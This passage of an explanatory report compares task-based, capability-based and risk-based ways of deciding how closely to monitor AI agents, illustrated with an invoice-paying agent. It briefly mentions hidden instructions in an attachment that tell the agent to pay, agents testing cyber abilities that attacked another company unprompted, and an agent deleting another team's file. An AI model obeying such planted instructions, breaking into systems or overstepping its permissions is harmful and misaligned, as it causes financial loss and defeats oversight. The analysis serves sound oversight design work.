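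A sample with no serious mistakes doesn't rule them out elsewhere. If *n* randomly chosen actions contain none, we can say with 95% confidence that the true rate is below 3/*n*. Checking 20 ledger entries a week gives a sample of 1,040 a year. If none had a serious mistake, the rate could still be as high as 0.29%, or 120 serious mistakes among the year's 41,600 entries. Sampling can show that ordinary mistakes cost more than the experts thought, but it will usually miss a rare, disastrous one.

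The company can use the same arithmetic to decide when to loosen its monitoring. The Singapore Consensus suggests relaxing approval requirements for agents that have demonstrated their reliability. Reviewing payments is no longer worth the cost once the error rate falls below about 0.09%. To be 95% confident that the rate was below that, the company would need about 3,200 correct payments in a row, which would take 11 weeks. It would have to check those payments against suppliers' statements, because an approved payment may still be wrong.

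## Comparison with choosing by what the model can do

Task ratings describe the work in one organisation. A company that trains AI models can't start from them, because accountants, hospitals and software firms will all use the same model. The leading developers instead base their safeguards on what the model can do, and apply them whatever job a customer gives it.

### From a dangerous ability to a safeguard

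In capability-based scoping, the developer names an ability that could lead to severe harm, builds tests for it, sets a threshold, and adds safeguards to any model that crosses it.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biological and chemical abilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* defines two thresholds by the harm a model could make possible. A model with "High" capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and one with "Critical" capability could open new ones. According to AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a model with High cybersecurity capability needs security controls, plus safeguards against misuse if outsiders can use it. AI Lab Watch also criticized the framework for not yet specifying the response to a Critical model and for giving no details of the tests.

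OpenAI had to work out that response in 2026. On 7 August, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that, after internal tests and expert assessments, it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in a coming model called Astra. After more tests, OpenAI concluded on 1 September that Astra met the threshold. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), "with the right tools and access, it can find previously unknown security flaws". It can then work out how to use those flaws to break into a wide range of well-defended systems without human direction.

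Two days later OpenAI released the model with stronger protections. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the company had trained Astra to refuse harmful cyber requests more reliably and added monitoring that can stop potentially unauthorised activity. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, puts the compute overhead of the new monitoring at about 20% and reports that OpenAI was already rewriting the framework in August.

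Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July, has four thresholds, two for chemical and biological weapons, one for sabotage by AI systems, and one for automated research. A model crosses the lower weapons threshold if it could significantly help someone with a basic technical background make a weapon capable of catastrophic damage. Anthropic's safeguards at that level include programs that block dangerous exchanges, exemptions for trusted users, and rewards for people who find ways around the blocks.

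The policy used to be stricter about what happens at a threshold. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the original version set out safeguards for each capability level and committed Anthropic to pause if it couldn't put them in place in time. Anthropic now considers fixed lists of future safeguards too rigid. It asks instead for a strong argument that the risk is low, and says it can't promise to follow its own industry-wide recommendations if competitors don't. It can still choose to pause. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that on 30 November 2026 the company stopped the general release of new advanced models so that safeguards could catch up.

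Google DeepMind introduced a framework of the same kind in 2024, with thresholds it calls Critical Capability Levels.

### Deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold

A tested threshold sounds more objective than a panel's opinion that a task deserves a 4. In practice, developers also rely heavily on judgement.

Anthropic's threshold for automated research shows why. A model crosses it if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The company also counts the threshold as met if AI progress reaches double its earlier rate and automation is a plausible cause. For example, if the computing power developers use and the efficiency of their algorithms each triple in a normal year, the combined gain is ninefold. Doubling that rate would mean making two years of progress in one, which is an 81-fold gain (9 × 9).

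That definition is precise, but no test of a single model can show whether it has been met. Anthropic (2026) acknowledged in February that an earlier version of this threshold was increasingly difficult to rule out, and that doing so required assessments "more subjective than we would like". In November the company decided that it had met the current version. According to a filing quoted in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), it based this decision on "what we expect from future models" and on its overall rate of progress. A day earlier, it had stated in the system card for its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, that the model did not meet the threshold. The two statements are compatible, because one is about a model and the other about where the research is heading. But a customer deciding how closely to monitor an agent running on Mythos would learn little from either.

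The people making these judgements also work for the company that wants to sell the model, so they have the same conflict of interest that makes a vendor a poor rater of its own agent's tasks. Anthropic's policy requires an outside review of its risk report if the report covers a model past the automated research threshold and the public version omits important information.

### Two models in one job, and one model in two jobs

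A capability test measures what a model could do in any deployment, while job task analysis identifies which actions matter in one deployment. Changing the model and the job separately shows this difference most clearly.

Suppose the invoice company is choosing between two models, one that gets 0.2% of payments wrong and another that gets 0.02% wrong. A wrong payment costs $4,000 on average with either, so the experts' consequence ratings stay the same. But if reviewers catch 80% of mistakes, reviewing a payment prevents $6.40 of expected loss with the first model and 64 cents with the second. At $3 a review, the company should have people approve the first model's payments but not the second's, unless it has a veto on large losses.

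Now suppose the company keeps the first model and also gives it to its legal department. The model's abilities and the developer's safeguards stay the same, but the critical actions change. In accounts, the agent could send money to a thief, while in the legal department it could miss a filing deadline or send a confidential document to the other side. No test of the model would identify these actions, because they depend on the department's work and on what the agent's login allows.

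Anthropic's policy makes some allowance for this. Its thresholds are headed "Capability or usage threshold", and the one for sabotage depends partly on how heavily people rely on the system and how much access it has to sensitive assets. US government agencies similarly rate a post by the damage its holder could do.

OpenAI also has separate rules for actions. Its "dots" are agents that run continuously and work across a user's apps. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) explains that users define what a dot can do on its own, and that a separate check takes place before it acts. So OpenAI uses capability thresholds to decide how to protect a model, and something closer to task rules to decide what an agent may do for a particular customer.

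### Harms that only one method would catch

The invoice agent's task inventory would never include "Find an unknown flaw in the bank's software". Nobody wants the agent to do it, it isn't a step in any real task, and an accounts clerk couldn't do it. Yet an agent running on a model like Astra might be able to. The rule that sends unlisted actions to a person gives some protection, but not much if the agent has a tool that can run any command.

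The attack on Hugging Face was a case of this kind. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* confirms that nobody told the agents to target the company. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI believes the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the incident. The agents were running with reduced safeguards so that OpenAI could test the full extent of their cyber abilities. Testing for a dangerous ability can therefore be dangerous, and a developer might reasonably rate it as a high-consequence task.

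Capability safeguards also protect against users with bad intentions. Job task analysis assumes that the company rating its agent's tasks wants them done properly. Someone who sets up an agent to break into other people's systems won't write an honest task list, so only the model's developer or host can stop them.

However, such safeguards can't easily separate good uses from bad ones. OpenAI acknowledged that its limits on Astra would block some legitimate work by agencies and businesses trying to fix their own security flaws. Anthropic's exemptions for trusted users are one way around this, but they again depend on knowing who is using the model and for what.

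However, a model far below every threshold for dangerous abilities can still type the wrong account number, and a weaker model will probably do so more often. The two methods can therefore rank the same models in opposite orders. A small, cheap model may need none of the extra safeguards that Astra needs, but still be the riskier choice for paying suppliers.

The thresholds are also far too high to catch ordinary business losses. Anthropic's policy focuses on catastrophic risks, and its higher weapons threshold concerns events with consequences comparable to or worse than those of COVID-19. A $50,000 payment to a thief could put a small company out of business, but it falls far below that threshold.

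### What existing tests cover

A company might use published benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks, instead of running its own tests to judge how well a model would do a job. In *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026) compared 43 agent benchmarks, with 72,342 tasks in total, with all 1,016 occupations in the US labour market to see how well the benchmarks represent the work people do.

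Many tasks in a benchmark are alike, so the researchers sampled from each benchmark until new tasks stopped adding new kinds of work, for a total of 10,288 tasks. A language model then matched each task to O\*NET's occupations and work activities. On 90 examples, the model and two human annotators agreed about 90% of the time.

The benchmarks turned out to be overwhelmingly about computing and mathematics, a field with 7.6% of US employment. Other fields also do most of their work on computers but have hardly any tests:

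| Field | Share of its work that is digital | Share of benchmark examples |
|---|---|---|
| Management | 88% | 1.4% |
| Architecture and engineering | 71% | 0.7% |
| Law | 70% | 0.3% |

The benchmarks covered work activities just as unevenly. They concentrated on getting information and working with computers, and included very little dealing with other people, which is part of almost every job. The researchers suspect that benchmark designers choose work that is convenient to test, with clear instructions and answers that a program can check. CoworkerBench is a more recent attempt to fill part of this gap, with 60 occupations and simulated colleagues.

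The invoice company has more relevant tests to use than most companies, because computing, business and office work were the only fields with tests covering many of the more complex tasks. Its legal department would have almost no relevant tests, and a high score on coding tests is weak evidence that a model can handle contracts. The company would have to build its own tests for legal work, starting with the tasks where mistakes would do the most harm.

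Even a benchmark from the right field would measure only how often an agent fails, not how serious the failures are. An agent that fails 5% of tasks by giving up gets the same score as one that fails 5% by paying the wrong supplier. The target success rate may also be too low. Wang and colleagues suggest choosing a rate, such as 80%, and giving the agent only tasks simple enough for it to reach that rate. That is reasonable for a first draft that someone will read, but the invoice company is deciding what to do about payments that are right 99.8% of the time.

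The imbalance matters when a company treats general test scores as evidence about a job the tests barely cover. It is no reason to criticise the tests behind the frontier frameworks, because the 43 benchmarks measure useful work and a cybersecurity threshold doesn't need to represent the labour market.

### Predicting mistakes from a model's abilities

Building a test for every task would take a lot of work, and the company would have to rerun all the tests for each new model. It might be quicker to measure a model's underlying abilities once and use them to predict which tasks it will get wrong. *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks* (Prunty, Tešić and colleagues, 2026) provides most of what this would need.

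They argue that a company can manage a system that fails fairly often if the failures are predictable, because the company knows where to put its checks. If the failures are unpredictable, people have to review everything or accept a risk they can't measure. They also think experts are good at describing what their own work requires but bad at guessing what an AI system can do. This is a good reason to ask accounts clerks what a mistake would cost, but not how often the agent will make one.

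#### Measuring the models

The researchers began with 18 mental abilities, such as planning, working memory and understanding other people. Two language models rated about 19,500 benchmark questions on how much of each ability they required, from 0 (none) to 5 (a level that few people reach). The researchers dropped two abilities because the models' ratings disagreed. One was attention and self-restraint, and the other was remembering to do something later. Both seem important for an agent that works unsupervised. The researchers merged the remaining 16 into eight groups of abilities that the questions tended to require together.

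They then gave the questions to six AI systems from Google and OpenAI and estimated each system's abilities from its right and wrong answers. For a question that relies on one ability, their model is

log-odds of success = *α* + *c* − *D*

where *c* is the system's level on that ability, *D* is the level the question demands, and *α* is a constant that all the systems share. For questions that need several abilities, the formula gives most weight to the one where the system falls furthest short.

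All six systems did best on factual knowledge, language and social understanding, and worst on planning, practical reasoning about cause and effect, and keeping track of things no longer in view. The strongest system, Gemini 3.1 Pro, stood out mainly for planning and combining information. Newer models have since overtaken all six, so the method is of more lasting interest than the scores.

#### Asking workers what their jobs require

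For the other half of the comparison, 410 employees in six areas of work, from warehousing to programming, completed a questionnaire that took about half an hour. Each chose the five most important activities in their job from a list of 18 that the researchers had adapted from O\*NET. For each chosen activity, they imagined building a robot helper, picked the five abilities it would need most, and divided 100 points among those abilities.

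People from participating companies and people recruited online gave similar answers. For a given activity, the two groups' points had an average correlation of 0.80. Nearly every activity relied on the same core of planning, knowledge, working memory, language and knowing how to carry out a procedure.

The researchers combined the two halves by averaging each system's ability scores, weighted by the workers' points. Because the activities had so much in common, the systems ranked in nearly the same order for all of them, with Gemini 3.1 Pro always first. Such a score can help a company choose a model, but it is much less useful for deciding which of that model's tasks to monitor.

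The averaging can also hide a weak ability behind a strong one. The six systems averaged 5.59 for factual knowledge and 0.29 for keeping track of things out of view. An activity weighted 80% on the first and 20% on the second would score 4.53, higher than the systems' average for language, yet the agent might fail whenever the activity depended on the weak ability. Prunty and colleagues' formula has a setting that gives more weight to the weakest ability, and anyone using the formula to find likely mistakes should raise it.

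#### Combining likelihood and cost

The scores are not probabilities, because the workers rated how important each ability was to a task, not how much of it the task demanded. Prunty and colleagues call this the main limitation on the workplace side. They suggest rating workplace tasks on the same 0-to-5 scales as the benchmark questions, which would let the formula predict how often a system will succeed.

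Their report multiplies suitability by a task's importance to find the best candidates for automation. For monitoring, a company would instead multiply the predicted chance of failure by the experts' ratings of how serious a mistake would be. For a new model, the company would need a new ability profile but could keep the ratings.

Nobody has tried this, and the predictions would probably be rough. In the formula above, raising or lowering a task's demand by one level changes the odds of failure by a factor of about 2.7. The two language models that rated the benchmark questions often disagreed, though usually by no more than one level. Suppose the predicted error rate for payments is 0.2%. If the demand rating is one level off, the true rate could be 0.07% or 0.54%. Reviewing payments is only worthwhile above about 0.09%, so an error of one level could change the decision.

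It wouldn't matter for changes to bank details, which are worth reviewing even at a far lower error rate. So the company could use an ability profile to decide the clear cases and choose which tasks to test first, then measure the error rate directly for tasks near the cut-off. For instance, if a new model was weak at planning, the company could start by testing tasks that need several steps in the right order.

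Prunty and colleagues tested the formula on 20 simulated systems and recovered their abilities well, but the simulation used the same assumptions as the formula. They haven't compared its predictions with mistakes in real work. The profiles describe models on their own, while an agent has tools and stored notes that can make up for a poor memory. Workers described what a task demands of a person, but a model may do the task differently.

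An ability profile also doesn't show whether a model will cheat. An agent that deletes another team's file to free up space doesn't lack any ability. Prunty and colleagues propose measuring tendencies such as risk tolerance and persistence in the same framework. Until someone does, the company would need a separate test for cheating, and it shouldn't treat a high ability score as a reason to monitor the agent less.

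## Comparison with choosing by risk

Risk-based scoping starts from a harm the company wants to prevent, rather than from a task or a model's abilities. The analyst works back to the harm's possible causes and estimates how likely each one is and how bad the result would be. The company then puts safeguards on the causes that pose the most risk.

### Working back from a harm

Suppose the invoice company starts from the harm "A payment goes to a thief". Suppose also that its agent has a seventh task, updating suppliers' phone numbers. The experts gave this task a 1 for consequence of error, because a wrong number usually costs a few minutes. The company might list these causes:

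| Cause | Agent's task and its consequence rating | Existing safeguard | How the safeguard could fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| A forged email asks for new bank details | Change bank details (5) | Someone phones the supplier | The thief has already got the agent to change the phone number on file |
| A thief sends an invoice for goods nobody ordered | Read an invoice (2) | A program looks for a matching order | The thief has copied a real order number |
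| Hidden instructions in an attachment tell the agent to pay | Release a payment (4) | A person approves the payment | The approver sees only the agent's summary |
| A dishonest employee edits an account number | None | The system logs every edit | Nobody reads the log |

The consequence ratings are useful here as estimates of severity, but they don't show why a task would go wrong, how likely that is, or what safeguards already exist. In the first row, the phone call protects the bank details only if the number on file is right, so a task rated 1 can disable the safeguard on a task rated 5. Experts who rate each task separately could easily overlook this.

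Existing safeguards also affect whether a review is worth its cost. Reviewing a payment costs $3 and prevents $6.40 of expected loss. Suppose the company adds a program that compares each payment with the original invoice and stops 60% of the wrong ones. If reviewers catch the same share of the remaining errors as before, each review now prevents only $2.56 of expected loss, which is less than the review costs, even though the consequence rating is still 4.

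This approach misses any harm that nobody thinks of. An analyst can check a task inventory against the agent's logs and permissions, but no similar record exists for harms that haven't happened. The likelihood of a harm is also hard to estimate when an attacker causes it. The company can count how often its agent misreads an invoice, but thieves change their methods, so last year's forged emails are a poor guide to next year's.

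### Failure mode and effects analysis

Engineers often work in the opposite direction, from each step of a process forward to its effects. In failure mode and effects analysis, a team lists the ways each step could fail and scores each failure, usually from 1 to 10, on severity (how bad the effect would be), occurrence (how likely the failure is) and detection (how likely it is to go unnoticed). The team multiplies the three scores to get a risk priority number and starts with the failures that have the highest numbers.

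With invented scores, part of the invoice company's analysis might look like this:

| Task | Failure | Severity | Occurrence | Detection | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read an invoice | Misreads the amount | 4 | 8 | 5 | 160 |
| Release a payment | Pays the same invoice twice | 6 | 4 | 3 | 72 |
| Change bank details | Mistypes the account number | 5 | 2 | 2 | 20 |
| Change bank details | Acts on a forged request | 9 | 3 | 8 | 216 |

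A job task analysis would give one rating to changing a supplier's bank details, but the task can go wrong in two ways that need different checks. Phoning the supplier would expose a forged request. It wouldn't catch a digit that the agent mistyped after the call, but a program could, by comparing the number entered with the one the supplier confirmed.

Safeguards also affect the analysis. If the phone call lowers the detection score for forged requests from 8 to 2, the product falls from 216 to 54, which is below the product for paying an invoice twice.

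Multiplying the scores has the same problem as multiplying frequency by consequence. A disaster with scores of 10, 2 and 2 gets 40 and ranks below a nuisance with scores of 2, 5 and 5, which gets 50. In 2019, the American and German car industries replaced the multiplied score in their joint handbook with a table that puts severity first, which is closer to a veto.

A low product can also be misleading. With a cut-off of 100, the forged request would drop off the company's list once staff started phoning suppliers. But the product would return to 216 if staff got busy and stopped phoning, or if the number on file was wrong, so the company needs to monitor the safeguard as well as the task.

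### Safety-critical tasks on oil platforms

Australia's offshore petroleum regulator, NOPSEMA, deals with this by defining critical tasks in terms of safeguards. Its paper *Critical task analysis* (2026) counts a task as critical if people do it to prevent an incident or stop it from getting worse. This includes work that keeps protective equipment in order. By the same logic, updating suppliers' phone numbers would be critical for the invoice company.

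NOPSEMA explains the idea with a bow-tie diagram. The event to avoid is in the middle, with hazards on the left, consequences on the right, and controls on both sides. A human error can defeat a control. The analyst chooses tasks that the controls depend on, breaks them down by hierarchical task analysis, and lists the possible errors in each operation.

In one of NOPSEMA's examples, a worker servicing a crane could set up a new engine mount incorrectly. The analyst estimates the probability of the error and its maximum consequence, then looks at what already prevents the error, reveals it or allows recovery. If the remaining risk isn't as low as reasonably practicable, the company adds controls, such as a mount that tolerates errors or a third-party check. Asking for the maximum consequence avoids the problem with O\*NET's question, which asks how serious the result would usually be. However,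 almost any task can look serious if the rater imagines the worst case, so the decision also has to take probability into account.

Miguez, Roels and Cameron (2019), in *Safety Critical Tasks and Management of Human Error*, describe how the oil company CNOOC and the consultancy DNV GL applied a similar method in UK waters:

1. They used the installation's bow-tie diagrams to list the equipment and processes that protect against major accidents.
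2. They listed the tasks that people do on them, using operating procedures, maintenance records and the judgement of technical staff.
3. They screened out tasks by weighing the consequence of an error, including whether other barriers existed, against how much the task relied on people.
4. They scored each remaining operations or maintenance task from 0 to 3 on five questions and added up the scores.
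5. They set aside tasks that scored 7 or less, and chose the rest for a detailed analysis of possible errors.

The five questions cover how hazardous the system is, whether the task introduces anything that could start a fire, whether it changes the equipment's isolation or set-up, how much damage an error could do, and whether the task overrides protective devices. A total of 10 or more means high criticality, and 8 or 9 means medium.

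This process combines the two traditions by using major hazards to choose which tasks go on the list and ratings to decide which of those get the most attention. The list also included office work that an analyst might not think of as dangerous, such as annual reviews of a platform's structure and the certification of its helicopter deck.

The scoring has familiar problems, though. The ignition question usually scored 0 because the electrical equipment was designed not to cause sparks, or because workers had isolated the process first. Most tasks therefore needed 10 of the remaining 12 points to count as high. Adding the scores can also hide a serious answer. For example, an error in a task on the most hazardous kind of system (3 points) could cause a major release with little chance of recovery (3 points). If the task involves only a simple valve change (1 point) and scores 0 on the other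 two questions, its total is 7 and it gets no detailed analysis. Letting a high score on the damage question override the total would prevent this.

Miguez and colleagues assessed more than 400 tasks and found the method generally fit for purpose. The sessions took a lot of time but got quicker with practice. The engineers didn't compare their rankings with later accidents, so the study is evidence that a company can carry out the method, but not that the method finds the right tasks.

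The invoice company could borrow the most useful part by adding one question to its rating form: "Does any safeguard depend on this task?" If so, the task should get at least the monitoring level assigned to the harm that the safeguard prevents, unless another safeguard also prevents that harm.

### A reliability profile for agents in finance

Banks have a practical reason to describe an agent's limits precisely, since regulators, customers and other banks may all want to know what it can do. Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, propose a standard document for this purpose. Hsu used to run the US agency that supervises national banks, and several of the group work with MLCommons, a non-profit organisation that develops AI benchmarks. Their September 2026 working draft defines the scope of an agent's profile as

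*S* = (*T*, *O*, *A*⁺, *A*⁻, *C*)

*T* is how independently the agent works, from T0, where it can only read and suggest, to T4, where it acts without approval inside limits that software enforces. *O* is the setting, including the use case, the customers, the jurisdiction and the consequences of failure. *A*⁺ and *A*⁻ are the classes of action that the agent may and may not take, and *C* is the set of controls around it. Together, these factors determine which tests the agent has to pass.

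One example is an agent that deals with problem payments at a bank. It works at T2, where a person approves every material action. It may read, analyse, draft and write to internal systems, but may not move money or contact anyone outside the bank. A tester would check that its login lacks the forbidden permissions, and would look at how long approvers take and how often they reject something. If the logs show that people approve by reflex, the agent counts as T3, even if it is configured as T2. This rule is sensible because the testers in Anthropic's trial blocked so few dangerous commands.

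The twelve classes of action run from reading data to creating other agents, in an order based mainly on reversibility. The invoice agent's tasks would probably fall into these:

| Task | Closest class | Reversibility of the class |
|---|---|---|
| Read an invoice | A1: read or retrieve | Not applicable |
| Post a ledger entry | A5: write internal | Reversible |
| Change a supplier's bank details | A5: write internal | Reversible |
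| Email a supplier | A7: external communication | Hard to reverse |
| Release a payment | A9: move funds | Irreversible |

Changing bank details falls into the same class as writing a case note. The edit itself is easy to undo, but a payment made because of it may not be. A bank could still catch the problem in other ways, since the profile also records how much the agent's actions could affect customers and the market, and Hsu and colleagues want testers to examine chains in which several agents together do something none could do alone. But the class itself does not show the risk, whereas an accounts clerk's rating of the task for consequence of error probably would.

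The profile is designed to expire quickly. In both of the draft's detailed examples, it lasts one month, or until the model, tools or controls change materially. A bank can keep costs down by compiling the basic version from its documents and settings, without running the agent. A stronger version requires tests, and the strongest requires an independent assessor to run them.

Hsu and colleagues haven't yet tried the profile on real deployments. As with task ratings, it is still unclear whether different reviewers would classify an agent the same way and which measures best predict real incidents.

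### Finding risks from a task list

A company can also start with a task list and ask what could go wrong with each task. La Malfa, Meegahapola and colleagues (2026), in *Unaccountable Delegation, Fading Skills*, did this for 2,078 computer-based tasks from O\*NET, covering 209 jobs. They had a language model, GPT-4o mini, write up to five risk scenarios for each task and label each scenario's severity and whether the agent was replacing or assisting a worker.

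This produced 8,356 scenarios, about four per task. The largest group, at 30.6%, was mistaken actions, such as misreading data or giving bad advice, and the model labelled 88% of these high or critical. In most of them, the agent was assisting a person who then acted on its mistake.

The second-largest group, at 21.3%, was the erosion of workers' abilities, mainly their habit of questioning and checking what the agent produces. Mitchell and colleagues warn of the same harm. Rating tasks one at a time would miss it because no single action causes it.

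The severity labels would make a poor cut-off, however. Judging by the percentages for each group, about 61% of the scenarios were labelled high or critical. Forty-five workers rated the plausibility of a sample of 450 scenarios at an average of 4.03 out of 5, but the researchers didn't ask them to rate severity. The scenarios also have no likelihoods, and La Malfa and colleagues warn that their percentages describe the collection, not how often these risks occur at work.

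The model also missed a category of risk. When the researchers added 222 real workplace incidents and 11 failures from a study of agents, they needed a new category for geopolitical and security risks, which none of the 8,356 generated scenarios fit. A newer model might do better, but a company that uses one to list risks should still compare the list with real incidents.

This method is probably most useful to the invoice company for producing a first draft. A model could suggest four failures for each task. Clerks could then remove the implausible ones, add any it missed, and score the resulting list for severity, occurrence and detection.

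### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act applies risk-based scoping to whole systems. It classes a system as high-risk if the system is a safety component of certain regulated products, or is such a product itself, and the product needs a third-party assessment. A system is also high-risk if its intended use is listed in Annex III of the Act, which covers eight areas, including education, employment, credit and law enforcement.

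Whether an agent is high-risk depends more on its use than on its design. In *AI Agents Under EU Law*, Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026) find that an agent that processes invoices and triggers payments would be high-risk if it assessed creditworthiness. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) limit this to the creditworthiness of people, not companies. The invoice agent would therefore not be high-risk, no matter how much money it moved, but it would be if the company used it to rank job applicants.

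This makes sense for a law that aims to protect health, safety and fundamental rights, but it doesn't help the company decide which payments to check. In *Regulating AI Agents*, Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) also criticise the Act for assuming that a system's risks stay fairly stable after release, an assumption that fits agents poorly.

The EU postponed the high-risk rules in an amendment that entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The rules for uses listed in Annex III will now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. Those for regulated products will apply from 2 August 2028, a year later than planned.

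#### Human oversight

Article 14 requires human oversight of high-risk systems. As Nannini and colleagues quote it, the oversight has to be "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy, and context of use". A provider can't avoid the high-risk class by adding a human approver, because systems in that class are already required to have oversight.

Nannini and colleagues suggest deciding on oversight action by action. They would sort an agent's work into domains, processes, types of decision and single actions, with each action inheriting the risk information of the levels above it. The system would then combine that information with live data, such as the model's confidence, so the same type of decision could get more oversight on one occasion than on another. They also consider the provider's basic compliance task to be a full inventory of the agent's external actions, data flows and connected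 systems, and of the people it affects. A company that had done a job task analysis would already have much of this inventory.

#### The exemption for minor tasks

Article 6(3) lets a provider exempt a system whose use is listed in Annex III if the system does one of four things:

- performs a narrow procedural task, such as sorting school applications by the grade applied for
- improves the result of work that a person has finished, such as making a text clearer
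- detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing a person's assessment unless someone properly reviews it
- prepares for an assessment, for instance by indexing or searching files

The exemption never covers profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate someone. Providers decide for themselves whether their systems qualify, so they have the same conflict of interest as a vendor that rates its own agent. They must still register exempt systems in an EU database, according to *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*, a summary by the law firm Steptoe.

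The reasoning behind the exemption is that such systems don't materially influence the decision. That is plausible when they work properly, but less so when they fail. The European Commission suggests that a system that flags incomplete visa forms so applicants can correct them could qualify. If it wrongly flagged a complete form, the applicant might miss a deadline before anyone had considered the application. Turning documents into structured data is another standard example of a narrow procedural task. But if the system read a mark of 91 as 19, a school could reject a good applicant.

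Mistakes like these carry over into later work, as they did in the failed runs that Wang and colleagues traced. The exemption depends on what a system is meant to do, so a task can count as minor under it and still rate as serious on consequence of error, which depends on what happens when the system goes wrong.

The draft guidelines partly fix this. They require the provider to classify linked parts as one system if together they materially influence a decision about a person, and they explicitly include agents. A document reader inside an agent that ranks applicants would therefore lose its exemption. A separate reader that passes its text to an admissions officer might keep it, even though the officer could rely on the same wrong mark. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation.

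The invoice company isn't subject to these rules, but it could make the same mistake by giving a task a low rating because it is "only" data entry.

### All three methods on the invoice agent

Some methods take much more work than others. Suppose a full inventory for the invoice agent has 50 tasks. Rating each on three scales takes 150 judgements per rater. If each task can fail in about four ways, as in the scenarios by La Malfa and colleagues, scoring every failure for severity, occurrence and detection takes 600. The company could save most of that work by following the offshore example, tracing a few of its worst harms back to the tasks and safeguards involved and analysing only those tasks in detail.

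Capability tests cost the company little if the model's developer has already run them, but it still has to measure how often the agent gets its own tasks wrong. The table compares the three methods for this agent:

| | Job task analysis | Capability-based scoping | Risk-based scoping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | A task inventory and ratings by people who know the work | Tests of the model and thresholds for dangerous abilities | Possible harms, their causes and likelihood, and existing safeguards |
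| What it flags | Releasing payments and changing bank details | An ability to break into other systems, if the agent runs on a model like Astra | Forged requests, hidden instructions, and phone numbers that a safeguard depends on |
| What it misses | Causes, weak safeguards and actions that nobody listed | Wrong payments and other harms specific to the company | Harms that nobody thought of |
| Cost to the company | Two or three days for a small team to list the tasks, plus 150 judgements per rater | Low if the developer runs the tests | Up to 600 judgements per rater, or far fewer if it starts from the worst harms |
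| When it goes out of date | When tools, permissions or procedures change | With each new model | When the model, tools or safeguards change, or attackers find a new method |
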